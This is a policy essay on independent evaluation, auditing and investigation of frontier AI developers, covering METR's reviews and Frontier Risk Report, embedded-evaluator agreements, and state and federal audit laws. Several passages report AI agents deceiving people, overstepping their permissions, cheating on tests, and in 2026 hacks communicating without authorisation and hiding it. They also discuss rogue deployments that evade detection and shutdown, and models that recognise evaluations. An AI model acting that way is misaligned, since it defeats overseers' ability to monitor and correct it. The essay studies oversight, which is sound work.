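Anthropic had the right to review METR's text before publication, again under a nondisclosure agreement. METR understood informally that the purpose was to prevent leaks, not to approve its conclusions, and Anthropic made no changes. The company had more influence earlier, through ordinary discussion of drafts. A previous version of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published one lists 9 and 3. Some of the difference came from Anthropic fixing its report. Reviewers hope for such fixes, but they also mean that readers of the final version see a stronger argument than the one Anthropic first made, and learn of the change only from a footnote.

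METR dealt with this in its next review, which covered Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) published separate reviews of the 11 February version and the revised 3 March version, and recommended the first review to readers. It again had an unredacted copy and again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but the disagreement over tests had sharpened. METR thought the model's ability to recognise evaluations might have weakened Anthropic's alignment assessment. It pointed to minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, which meant there could be more like it still undiscovered.

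The harshest review was METR's of May 2026, which covered the part of Anthropic's February risk report about models that automate research. Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk from this source was very low, and cited a survey of its own staff about how they used the model. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. The survey was small, its questions were coarse, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". In addition, its argument dealt with full automation of AI research, but models could speed up that research substantially, and increase the danger, well before they fully automated it.

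METR still accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of evidence from outside the report. METR's own evaluations suggested that the model couldn't automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported it doing so. In March, METR had also said it would be less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Both reviews therefore relied partly on evidence from after the release, which a reviewer advising before a release wouldn't have. Neither review could have influenced the decision to release Opus 4.6.

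The May review also did not cover secrecy. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic didn't ask for comment on any specific redactions, although its report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including the survey and internal tests of research ability. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with the company, but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. A company can avoid redactions by leaving sensitive evidence out of a document from the start, so a review limited to redactions would not cover that evidence.

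In all three reviews, METR assessed an argument that the company had made. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls this confirmation: the assessor examines how the developer reached its conclusions and whether the evidence supports them. It contrasts this with assessments in which the outsider applies independent methods. Confirmation requires the company to put its reasoning in writing, where an expert can find the weak step, and a small team can do the work in a few months. But the company decides which dangers the argument covers and collects most of the evidence. In the May review, METR rejected the company's argument but accepted its conclusion. A company could also argue soundly about the dangers it chose to discuss and overlook the one that matters.

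### The Frontier Risk Report

In the same month, METR published its own argument, the *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. METR chose the question, which was whether AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) working inside these companies could deliberately cause harm, and whether they would. It focused on what it calls a rogue deployment, a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. METR sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity, according to its announcement, which Backlist reproduces in *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

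All four companies let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' reasoning. They also gave METR non-public information, such as how they use agents internally. METR wrote a private report for each company and one public report on all four, and no company could veto the public report's text. Neal & Leroy, the law firm that negotiated the agreements for METR, says the report is over 300 pages long.

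METR's *Progress Report* (2026) assessed AI agents' means, or capabilities, with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. It found that agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They did much worse on tasks that needed strategic judgement, stealth or a good sense of what an opponent would do.

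To assess agents' motives, METR collected incidents from public documents, private company reports, and its own tests, in which agents often cheated. It gave little weight to artificial demonstrations of bad behaviour. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their permissions to finish the work or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent took extreme action to gain long-term power.

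METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) recounts that in the hacks of summer 2026, OpenAI's agents communicated with each other without authorisation and tried to hide what they had done. That doesn't confirm METR's forecast, which was about agents that resist detection and shutdown, but it supports the May findings on motive.

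This kind of conclusion is much more useful than a verdict on a single model. It covers the systems the companies were running internally, including unreleased ones, and METR can repeat the exercise. METR says its broad access let it bound the risk without the caveats its earlier projects needed.

METR still had to take some of the evidence on trust. Its confidence that monitoring would work depended partly on the companies' statements that they hadn't intentionally trained models' reasoning to look legible, and partly on information about model architecture, which showed that the best models couldn't do long chains of reasoning silently. The companies privately reported only the incidents they had noticed and chosen to share. The public report pools its findings, and the detailed findings went to each company, so readers may not be able to tell whose safeguards were weak. All four companies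 stayed in the pilot although each could have left quietly, but some might leave the next round if the findings are worse.

### Desks inside Anthropic

After the summer's incidents, the companies began to offer outside evaluators as a safeguard that wouldn't require them to slow down. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed bringing evaluators into the laboratories and giving them the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman of OpenAI promised on 12 September to do the same. At the end of the month, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It listed independent evaluation as one of four safety measures but didn't describe how to carry it out.

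Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the companies' talks with evaluators, who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. Ideas included having company staff watch the embedded teams at work and barring evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at a second at the same time. One of the sources said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on by 8 October. Anthropic told Reuters that the earlier description didn't fit all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied that it wanted to approve the full text of reports.

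More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter asking that evaluators have control over their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and disclose any redactions and limits on access.

Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes a three-tier scheme.

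In the first tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that had already published a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, started in this tier by reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards. Evaluators in the second tier get more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic may redact their work and they may publicly challenge the redactions. Evaluators in the third tier have similar publication rights and almost as much access as an employee. In October, METR was the only evaluator in the third tier. Anthropic was also in talks with Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents had hacked, and was working out terms with Faculty, an AI business owned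 by Accenture.

Anthropic gave up any veto over what METR writes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can demand redactions only in narrowly defined categories, and METR may publicly disagree with a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the hidden information. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, adds that Anthropic encourages employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. A year earlier, METR was waiting for volunteers to answer a message on the company's chat system.

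Press accounts disagree about whether the deal lets METR see customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. According to Reuters, all three remain off limits. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* and UA.News describe them instead as grounds for redaction, which would mean that METR may see at least some of the material but can't publish it. The difference matters most for architecture, because METR used architectural information in the *Frontier Risk Report* to rule out long stretches of hidden reasoning. If METR can no longer see that information, the embedded team knows less on this point than METR knew in the spring, and has to rely on Anthropic for a fact that determines whether monitoring a model's reasoning is worthwhile.

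METR has also continued to review Anthropic's own arguments. According to its list of updates, METR published reviews of two sections of the August risk report on 20 October and 5 November. The list also includes an independent assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in October. METR made this assessment itself, after finding Anthropic's evidence on an overlapping subject inadequate in May.

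### OpenAI's four assessors, and Google's sealed test

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. It promised them "deep access" to internal models and systems, including source code, training data and conversations with the researchers responsible, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Each organisation has a set topic to assess. The table draws on the announcements by OpenAI and the assessors, as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* by the blogger thezvi.

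| Assessor | Question | Main evidence | Notable limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and would safeguards detect it? | Selected models and training versions, training data, records of interventions, flagged behaviour | Needs OpenAI's attestation, or independent proof, to publish what employees say |
| METR | What misaligned behaviour appeared in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward)? | Versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | One run only |
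| Transluce | How good are OpenAI's alignment tests, and what do they miss? | Selected models, the tests and their results, documents behind OpenAI's safety cases | Six weeks at first, and no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What is happening inside models during training? | Model internals | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

Apollo's terms are described in the most detail. Six of its people will work within OpenAI for four months and write two public reports, which will list the questions they couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential material, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects what readers can judge. The rule about what employees tell Apollo is more restrictive. For example, if an engineer says that a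 safeguard was switched off for a month, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits the conclusions. The rule is a sensible guard against gossip, but it also gives OpenAI a say over whether Apollo can publish employees' claims that have no written record.

METR works for both Anthropic and OpenAI, but on different terms. Anthropic lets METR publish on the company's risks, incidents and practices in general. OpenAI lets METR set its own priorities, but only within a single training run. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this is less than METR had proposed, and METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents. OpenAI and METR have agreed in outline on a broader assessment of monitoring, though not yet on its scope.

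thezvi welcomes the agreements and the choice of assessors, but argues that they fall well short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised in September. The assessors can't read OpenAI's internal chat system, they can talk only to certain people, and none of them has the task of checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate whom thezvi quotes, calls the METR arrangement extremely narrow, though reasonable as a first step. On the published terms the criticism looks fair. OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase and plans an eight-week second assessment with Transluce in early 2027, with wider access, so the gap may narrow.

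Shortly after the September promises, the research organisation GovAI published a standard for such assessments. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that assessments be continuous and that evaluators publish detailed reports at least quarterly. The assessments should cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, the security controls and permissions around those agents, and model alignment. OpenAI's first phase touches on monitoring and alignment, but its engagements are limited in length.

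Google DeepMind took part in METR's pilot, and Google signed the White House accord. The double-blind evaluation with AVERI that it publicised in August 2026 had a different purpose, which Isaac and colleagues present as building trust in benchmark results for proprietary models. The evaluation did not let AVERI question engineers or follow up odd log entries, which is the work reviewers go inside a company to do.

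### The dismissals at OpenAI

While these contracts were under negotiation, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. They went public the following week, on 8 October. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face hack, and Korbak had been the main technical contact for the outside inquiry into it by METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit.

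Balesni and Korbak linked their dismissals to their contacts with outside safety organisations. Balesni wrote that OpenAI said it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to such organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. Korbak wrote that the only reason OpenAI gave him was the way he communicated with METR, and that it put nothing in writing. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes him as adding, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." He believed the real reason was that he had been warning for months about a growing inability to monitor what agents think. Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She said she had once had access to it for work and the IT department had failed to remove that access.

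OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes a statement from the company's research leaders, who said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust beyond what the three fired researchers had described. OpenAI told NPR, in a report carried by KJZZ, that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. The company said it agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' open letter, including continued work with outside evaluators. METR declined to comment.

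Outsiders can't settle who is right, because OpenAI hasn't published what the three researchers are supposed to have done. But even by the company's account, the dispute partly concerned work with an outside evaluation group. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which people familiar with the matter said the researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with a safety organisation. They may well have, and a company has to be able to enforce its confidentiality rules. But an evaluator's job is to ask employees for information that the company would rather keep private. Employees who can't tell which answers are permitted, and who have just seen colleagues lose their jobs, are safest saying as little as possible. The three researchers said their former colleagues were already afraid.

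Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI hasn't done so outright, since it signed with METR in November, but Balesni sees the limits on the new assessments as part of the same retreat. He says that in the week he left, outside auditors were negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access, and nobody could tell him why they had to do this after Altman's promise.

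### What a contract leaves with the company

A company that grants access by contract decides who reviews its work and what they examine. Anthropic had SecureBio review the chemical and biological chapter of its August risk report. *Review of the CB risk determination* notes that when Anthropic assessed the same dangers for Claude Mythos 5.1, it disclosed no outside evaluation or assessment of the non-public evidence, even though its assessment relied largely on subjective evidence and the company had become less confident in it. No rule required Anthropic to treat the two cases alike.

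The company also has a large say in what counts as confidential. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information readers need to judge a model's risk can be information a laboratory regards as crucial intellectual property. Some existing contracts, one of which Reuters saw, can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Companies do have reason to worry about leaks. In August, METR disclosed two security incidents of its own. In one, attackers stole a key to public models, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. The right to object publicly to a redaction, which METR has at Anthropic, is a fair compromise between these interests. Readers at least learn that there is a dispute, and a company that hides too much damages its reputation.

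An evaluator's own caution is harder to prevent by contract. After the Hugging Face inquiry, OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report by METR and Redwood, and the two nonprofits also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from the redactions, nothing important to their conclusions was removed. To their credit, they also acknowledged, as Reuters reports, that when making judgement calls about drafting and redaction they considered the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know, "whether explicitly or implicitly", that they give something up for their privileged access. This caution can affect a report even if the company never uses its veto, and removing the veto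 would not prevent it.

METR's history with Anthropic is some evidence that an evaluator can criticize a company without losing access. In May 2026 METR publicly called Anthropic's evidence on a major risk inadequate, and in October it got more access than any other evaluator. But this is only one company, in a year when public alarm made outside scrutiny valuable to it, and METR had agreed with the overall conclusion of every report it had reviewed up to that point. Nobody yet knows how a company would respond if an embedded evaluator concluded that a model was too dangerous to use.

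According to UA.News, Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to banking, where regulators station permanent examiners in the largest banks. METR's desks and daily access are similar to the examiners', but METR is there because Anthropic agreed to it. Bank examiners are there by law, and a bank that dislikes their findings can't refuse to have them back.

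## Audits required by law or promised by companies

From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year, although each company will still choose its own. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, Senate Bill 315, in July 2026, after votes of 52 to 5 in the state Senate and 110 to 0 in the House (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the state acted despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to any state law regulating AI developers.

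### How an Illinois audit will run

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires "large frontier developers" to be audited. These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later. Because of the revenue test, a company with billions of dollars from investors but little revenue could train a very powerful model without an audit.

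The company chooses and pays the auditor, subject to some rules against conflicts of interest. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could apparently qualify by bringing in such specialists.

The auditor's main task is to determine whether the company has "substantially complied" with Section 10 of the Act. That section requires the company to publish and follow a safety framework covering ten subjects, including its danger thresholds, its safeguards, the security of its model weights and its internal use of models. The company must also publish a report with each new model, send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Levi and colleagues describe the audit as covering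 the company's obligations under the Act in general, but the Act limits it to Section 10, which doesn't include the duties to report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. The auditor can still check whether the company responded to incidents as described in its framework, since the framework must cover incident response.

The company must give the auditor access to all materials "reasonably necessary" to the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the Act. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. The access clause mentions only materials. An auditor could argue that staff interviews or model tests are also necessary, but the Act doesn't clearly give a right to either. This is a serious omission if Maurice Chiodo is right that auditors primarily need access to people. The Act also doesn't set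 a level of assurance, so a quick review of documents might satisfy it, as might a months-long check of logs.

The lead auditor then signs a report. It must state whether the company substantially complied, explain any material deviation and the reasons for it, and recommend ways to improve compliance. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have enough authority. The auditor names the people who did the work, discloses their conflicts of interest, and describes the methods and the kind of information they reviewed. This description should show readers whether the auditor examined logs or only read policies.

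Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general, and keep the full version for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

Nobody in the state government has a clear right to demand the unredacted report. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) found no explicit right, and the statute's text supports that reading. One clause lets the agency and the attorney general see the report on request, but only "with redactions", which adds little to the redacted copy they already receive. Another clause exempts any unredacted report "in the possession of" either body from freedom-of-information requests. Legislators therefore seem to have expected that the state would sometimes hold one, but the exemption doesn't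 oblige a company to hand one over. An attorney general who sued a company could probably obtain the full report as evidence, but the grounds for suing might be in the redacted passages.

The company must describe and justify its redactions as far as secrecy permits, but the Act contains no procedure for an official to compare the redacted report with the original. The first redacted report could also take a long time to arrive, because the duty to have a framework starts on the same day as the duty to hire an auditor, and the Act sets no deadline for finishing the first audit.

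### California regulates the auditors

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, impose most of the Illinois law's other duties but don't require an audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that both laws make large developers describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards. The developers decide how to use those third parties.

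On 9 September 2026, California Governor Newsom signed two bills that set rules for AI auditors, again without requiring frontier developers to undergo an audit. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains how the bills fit together. Under AB 1405, from 2029 only auditors on a state register may carry out "covered" audits, which assess the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Auditors must describe the audit's limits in each report and keep the report for at least ten years. SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier, in which the state designates auditors with proven expertise as independent verification organizations (IVOs).

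A developer's incentive to commission one of these audits is partly legal. If someone sues over harm from a model, the fact that the company had an audit under SB 813 "is relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. According to Mondaq, this suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. This incentive is much weaker than a legal duty, because a company that expects a bad result can choose not to order an audit.

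California may go further. On 18 September Newsom ordered officials to bring parts of the scheme forward to 2027. He also asked for recommendations by 16 November on whether to place IVOs inside frontier developers and have them verify the companies' frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments. Another law signed that month requires independent child-safety audits of companies that operate companion chatbots, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*.

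### Two checks in the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would create a national counterpart to the Illinois audit and add a more demanding check for the biggest companies. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the bill in July 2026, and the House referred it to committee. Congress hadn't passed it by early December. Unpassed bills lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it.

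The first check is an annual compliance audit of "large" developers, meaning companies that had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. The spending test would cover many well-funded laboratories that fall below the Illinois revenue threshold. The auditor would determine whether the company had followed its own published framework. Much of the wording matches the Illinois law, but the bill gives the auditor access to "personnel" and "systems" as well as materials and records.

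The federal government would also see more of the audit report than Illinois will. A developer that redacts a document it publishes under this part of the bill would have to send an unredacted copy to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official who would run the scheme. Another clause lets the Under Secretary request only a redacted version of the audit report, but the broader duty to send unredacted copies still appears to cover it.

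"Very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would have to undergo the compliance audit and also hire an IVO, which under this bill is an organisation that the Under Secretary has licensed. The IVO would continually assess whether the company's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate, including those for models used only internally.

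The IVO could request unredacted materials, records, systems and staff interviews at any time during its work, and the company would have to provide them promptly. The company could impose security rules, but only ones "narrowly tailored" to protect its secrets. If the company materially limited the scope of the assessment or the IVO's access, the IVO would have to describe the limit in its report. Readers of METR's early reviews relied on METR to disclose such limits voluntarily.

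At least every six months, the IVO would send a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer could still discuss problems with the IVO during the assessment, as Anthropic did with METR in 2025, but it couldn't respond to a finished report before the government had seen it.

The developer would then have 14 days to tell the IVO what it planned to do about any recommendations. The IVO would have another seven days to give its opinion on whether the plan was good enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would have to send that opinion to the Under Secretary and publish a redacted version of the report. Federal or participating state officials who thought a redaction too broad could ask the Under Secretary to review it against the original.

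The bill would also require the IVO to file a supplementary report within seven days of concluding that a new capability or a change to a model meant an earlier favourable finding no longer held. If the IVO concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could issue an emergency order.

### A developer that keeps weak promises

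A hypothetical company, Larkfield, shows why the bill contains both checks. Larkfield's framework requires staff to ask each new model 200 questions about engineering viruses before release, with web search switched off. If the model answers at least 90% correctly, Larkfield must add filters against misuse. If it scores lower, Larkfield may release it without the filters once a safety committee has approved the result.

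The newest model scores 84%. The committee signs, and Larkfield publishes the score and releases the model without filters. A compliance auditor repeats the test, gets 84% again, and confirms from the records that the committee signed before the release. The auditor correctly reports that Larkfield substantially complied with its framework.

An IVO asks why the threshold is 90%, and nobody at Larkfield can give a reason. The IVO finds that practising virologists average 55% on the same questions, and that the model scores 93% with web search, which every customer has. Larkfield is therefore selling a model that does much better than experts on a dangerous subject, without the filters that its own framework would require if the test matched real use. The IVO reports a material weakness and recommends a lower threshold and testing with search switched on.

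Larkfield's framework would probably be lawful in Illinois, where the statute requires a company to describe how it sets its thresholds but doesn't specify how strict they must be. The FRONTIER Act might not allow it, because the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks by regulation. If those requirements were strict, even a compliance audit would partly test whether a framework is adequate.

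If Larkfield had promised to retest its models every month and missed a month, a compliance auditor might record a deviation, even though the public would be safer than under the original framework. In Illinois, a company can be fined for breaking its own framework but not for writing an undemanding one, so a careful lawyer would advise it to promise less. An adequacy assessment removes some of this incentive because the assessor can criticize a company for promising too little.

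Compliance audits are still worth having. They check whether a company keeps its own safety commitments, which is not the job of any of OpenAI's four assessors. Their conclusions also depend less on opinion. Two competent auditors should agree on whether a committee signed a form before a release, but they could easily disagree on whether a 90% threshold is too high.

The FRONTIER Act's standard leaves much room for such disagreement. The IVO must judge whether the company achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Nobody has a reliable way to measure either the benefits or the risk. A company could also defend weak safeguards by forecasting enormous benefits, even if the people exposed to the risk would receive few of them.

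### Which laws would survive

If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, Illinois might never enforce its own audit requirement. Section 9 of the bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, or incident reporting. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect minors, and apply their general laws. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act, and SB 315 as examples of laws the clause targets. California's auditor register might survive because its obligations fall on auditors rather than developers.

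Supporters of a single national rule worry that companies will have to satisfy several slightly different regimes. The Business Software Alliance, an industry association, made this complaint about California's new audit laws, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported the laws but also urged Congress to adopt mandatory national requirements, and Newsom's office called for robust federal regulation on the day it announced the laws.

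So far, there is little evidence that state laws impose a heavy duplicate burden. Latham & Watkins advises developers that programmes they have built for California and New York should need only modest adjustments for Illinois, apart from the audit. DLA Piper thinks the three laws arguably already amount to a national standard. The argument that the burden is duplicated would be stronger if several states each required their own audit, but only Illinois does now.

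Replacing the Illinois law with the federal one would also leave gaps. A company with $600 million in annual revenue that had spent $900 million on AI over three years could need an audit in Illinois but would fall below the federal spending threshold. There might also be a period when neither law required an audit, because Section 9 has no delayed start date and the first federal audits would come due a year after enactment. In exchange, state attorneys general could opt in to receive reports under the federal law and sue companies that broke it.

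The Illinois Act avoids duplication in another way. It lets the state agency designate a federal law as equivalent if that law is at least roughly as strict and requires independent audits. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal law, and Illinois will treat the developer as compliant to the extent that it does. The state requirement stays in place until the agency designates a federal law.

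### The White House accord

The federal government's only agreement with the companies on outside audits so far is voluntary. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control that each company should set up:

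1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and after release. These should cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and stop models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own check of the controls.
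4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from everyone involved and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

The design has some merit, because an external auditor who reports to independent directors is harder for managers to ignore than one who reports only to management. But the National Law Review points out that the accord sets no auditor qualifications, independence standards, testing methods or reporting requirements, and no duty to publish the results. It also has no penalties, and no federal agency supervises it. Trump called it "morally binding". He also suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

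Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls are operating as intended. Because the company decides what the controls are intended to do, this is closer to a compliance audit than to an adequacy assessment, and Larkfield could pass it.

The accord did mark a change in the administration's position. According to Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience", and officials had distrusted many of the best-qualified evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slowing AI development. Eastland also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had committed to independent evaluators before the meeting. This makes it hard to credit the accord with the access the two companies granted later in the autumn. Under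 the accord, the four layers could become law "over time".

| | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act compliance audit | FRONTIER Act IVO assessment | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law, with audits from 2028 | Bill | Bill | Voluntary |
| Main question | Did the company meet its duties under Section 10, including following its own framework? | Did the company follow its own framework? | Are its framework and safeguards good enough? | Do its controls work as intended? |
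| Frequency | Yearly | Yearly | Ongoing, with reports at least every six months | Not specified |
| Access | Necessary materials | Necessary materials, records, staff and systems | The same, on request | Not specified |
| Who gets the full report | The company | The company and, apparently, the Under Secretary | The company and the Under Secretary, and the US attorney general on request | The board committee |

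### Whether there are enough standards and auditors

Critics object that mandatory audits depend on a profession that hardly exists yet. Latham & Watkins expects few candidates to qualify for the Illinois work in the short term, because financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or sufficient independence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026), a commentary on proposals for a federal framework, warns that third-party audits and severe-risk evaluations rely on methods, measures and certified assessors "that do not yet exist", and that creating them will take several years. If a law requires audits before then, companies may buy reassuring reports that mean very little.

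The usual reply is that mandates create both the auditors and the standards. Firms have little reason to train frontier AI auditors until they have customers, and developers have little reason to pay for audits that their competitors avoid. There is already some evidence that mandates increase demand. Within weeks of the Illinois signing, Latham & Watkins was advising developers to start looking for auditors, including among cybersecurity audit firms, and Levi and colleagues were suggesting a trial audit before 2028. The cost shouldn't be prohibitive. At the low end, an AAL-2 audit costs $1 million, which is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company the Illinois law covers.

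Illinois requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but doesn't direct any agency to define these for frontier AI. The first auditors will have to decide what counts as a "material" deviation, and the companies they audit will choose which auditor to hire. California has made more provision for standards. SB 813 sets up working groups to gather outside views on AI safety standards, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. Under the FRONTIER Act, each applicant for an IVO licence would propose its own tests and methods, and the Under Secretary would approve or reject them and set minimum requirements for assessments. Applicants could try different approaches, and the government could revoke a licence if an IVO's methods became obsolete.

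The objection also applies much more strongly to adequacy assessments than to compliance audits. An auditor can check release records, interview the people who signed them and repeat a company's test with existing methods. To judge whether a frontier model's safeguards are good enough, an auditor would need an agreed way to measure dangerous capabilities and an agreed level of acceptable risk, and neither exists. This is a good reason to start with compliance audits and add adequacy assessments later, but not to wait until the auditing profession is fully developed before requiring either.

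The FRONTIER Act roughly follows this order. Compliance audits would begin a year after enactment. The duty to hire an IVO would begin a year after the Under Secretary first licensed one able to take a client. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report annually on whether there were enough IVOs. The bill would also protect licensed IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed, which should attract more applicants but would weaken their incentive to assess models carefully.

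Tying the duty to the first licence means companies wouldn't have to hire assessors who don't exist, but an administration hostile to outside assessment could delay the duty indefinitely by licensing nobody. Federal officials recently distrusted the best-qualified evaluators, so Congress would be wise to set a deadline for the Under Secretary to either license an IVO or explain publicly why no applicant was good enough.

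## Investigation powers: compelling evidence and examining incidents

When one company's AI agent breaks into another company's computers, an investigator starts from the break-in and tries to answer a specific question, such as which model did it, who knew about it, or whether the first company broke a rule. An annual audit would be a poor way to find out why the break-in happened, because the auditor would arrive months later, use criteria written before the break-in, and would probably look at a sample of the records.

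Suppose Larkfield, the hypothetical developer with the weak framework, runs ten million agent sessions a month, and in one of them an agent gets into the network of a real hospital supplier. An auditor who reads 3,000 random sessions has a 0.03% chance of drawing that one. An investigator who has heard from the supplier can ask for that session by date. If Larkfield replies that it no longer has the records, the auditor can report a gap, while an investigator with legal powers can demand an explanation and seek a penalty if it is false.

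The penalty for refusing to answer has to be separate from any penalty for the incident. An investigation can end in a fine or a lawsuit, so a company would be sensible to stay silent if the penalty for silence were lighter than the consequences of a damaging answer. The threat of punishment also makes investigations slow and formal, because the company's lawyers vet every answer and the company usually has a right to see the evidence and reply before it is punished.

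### The European sequence

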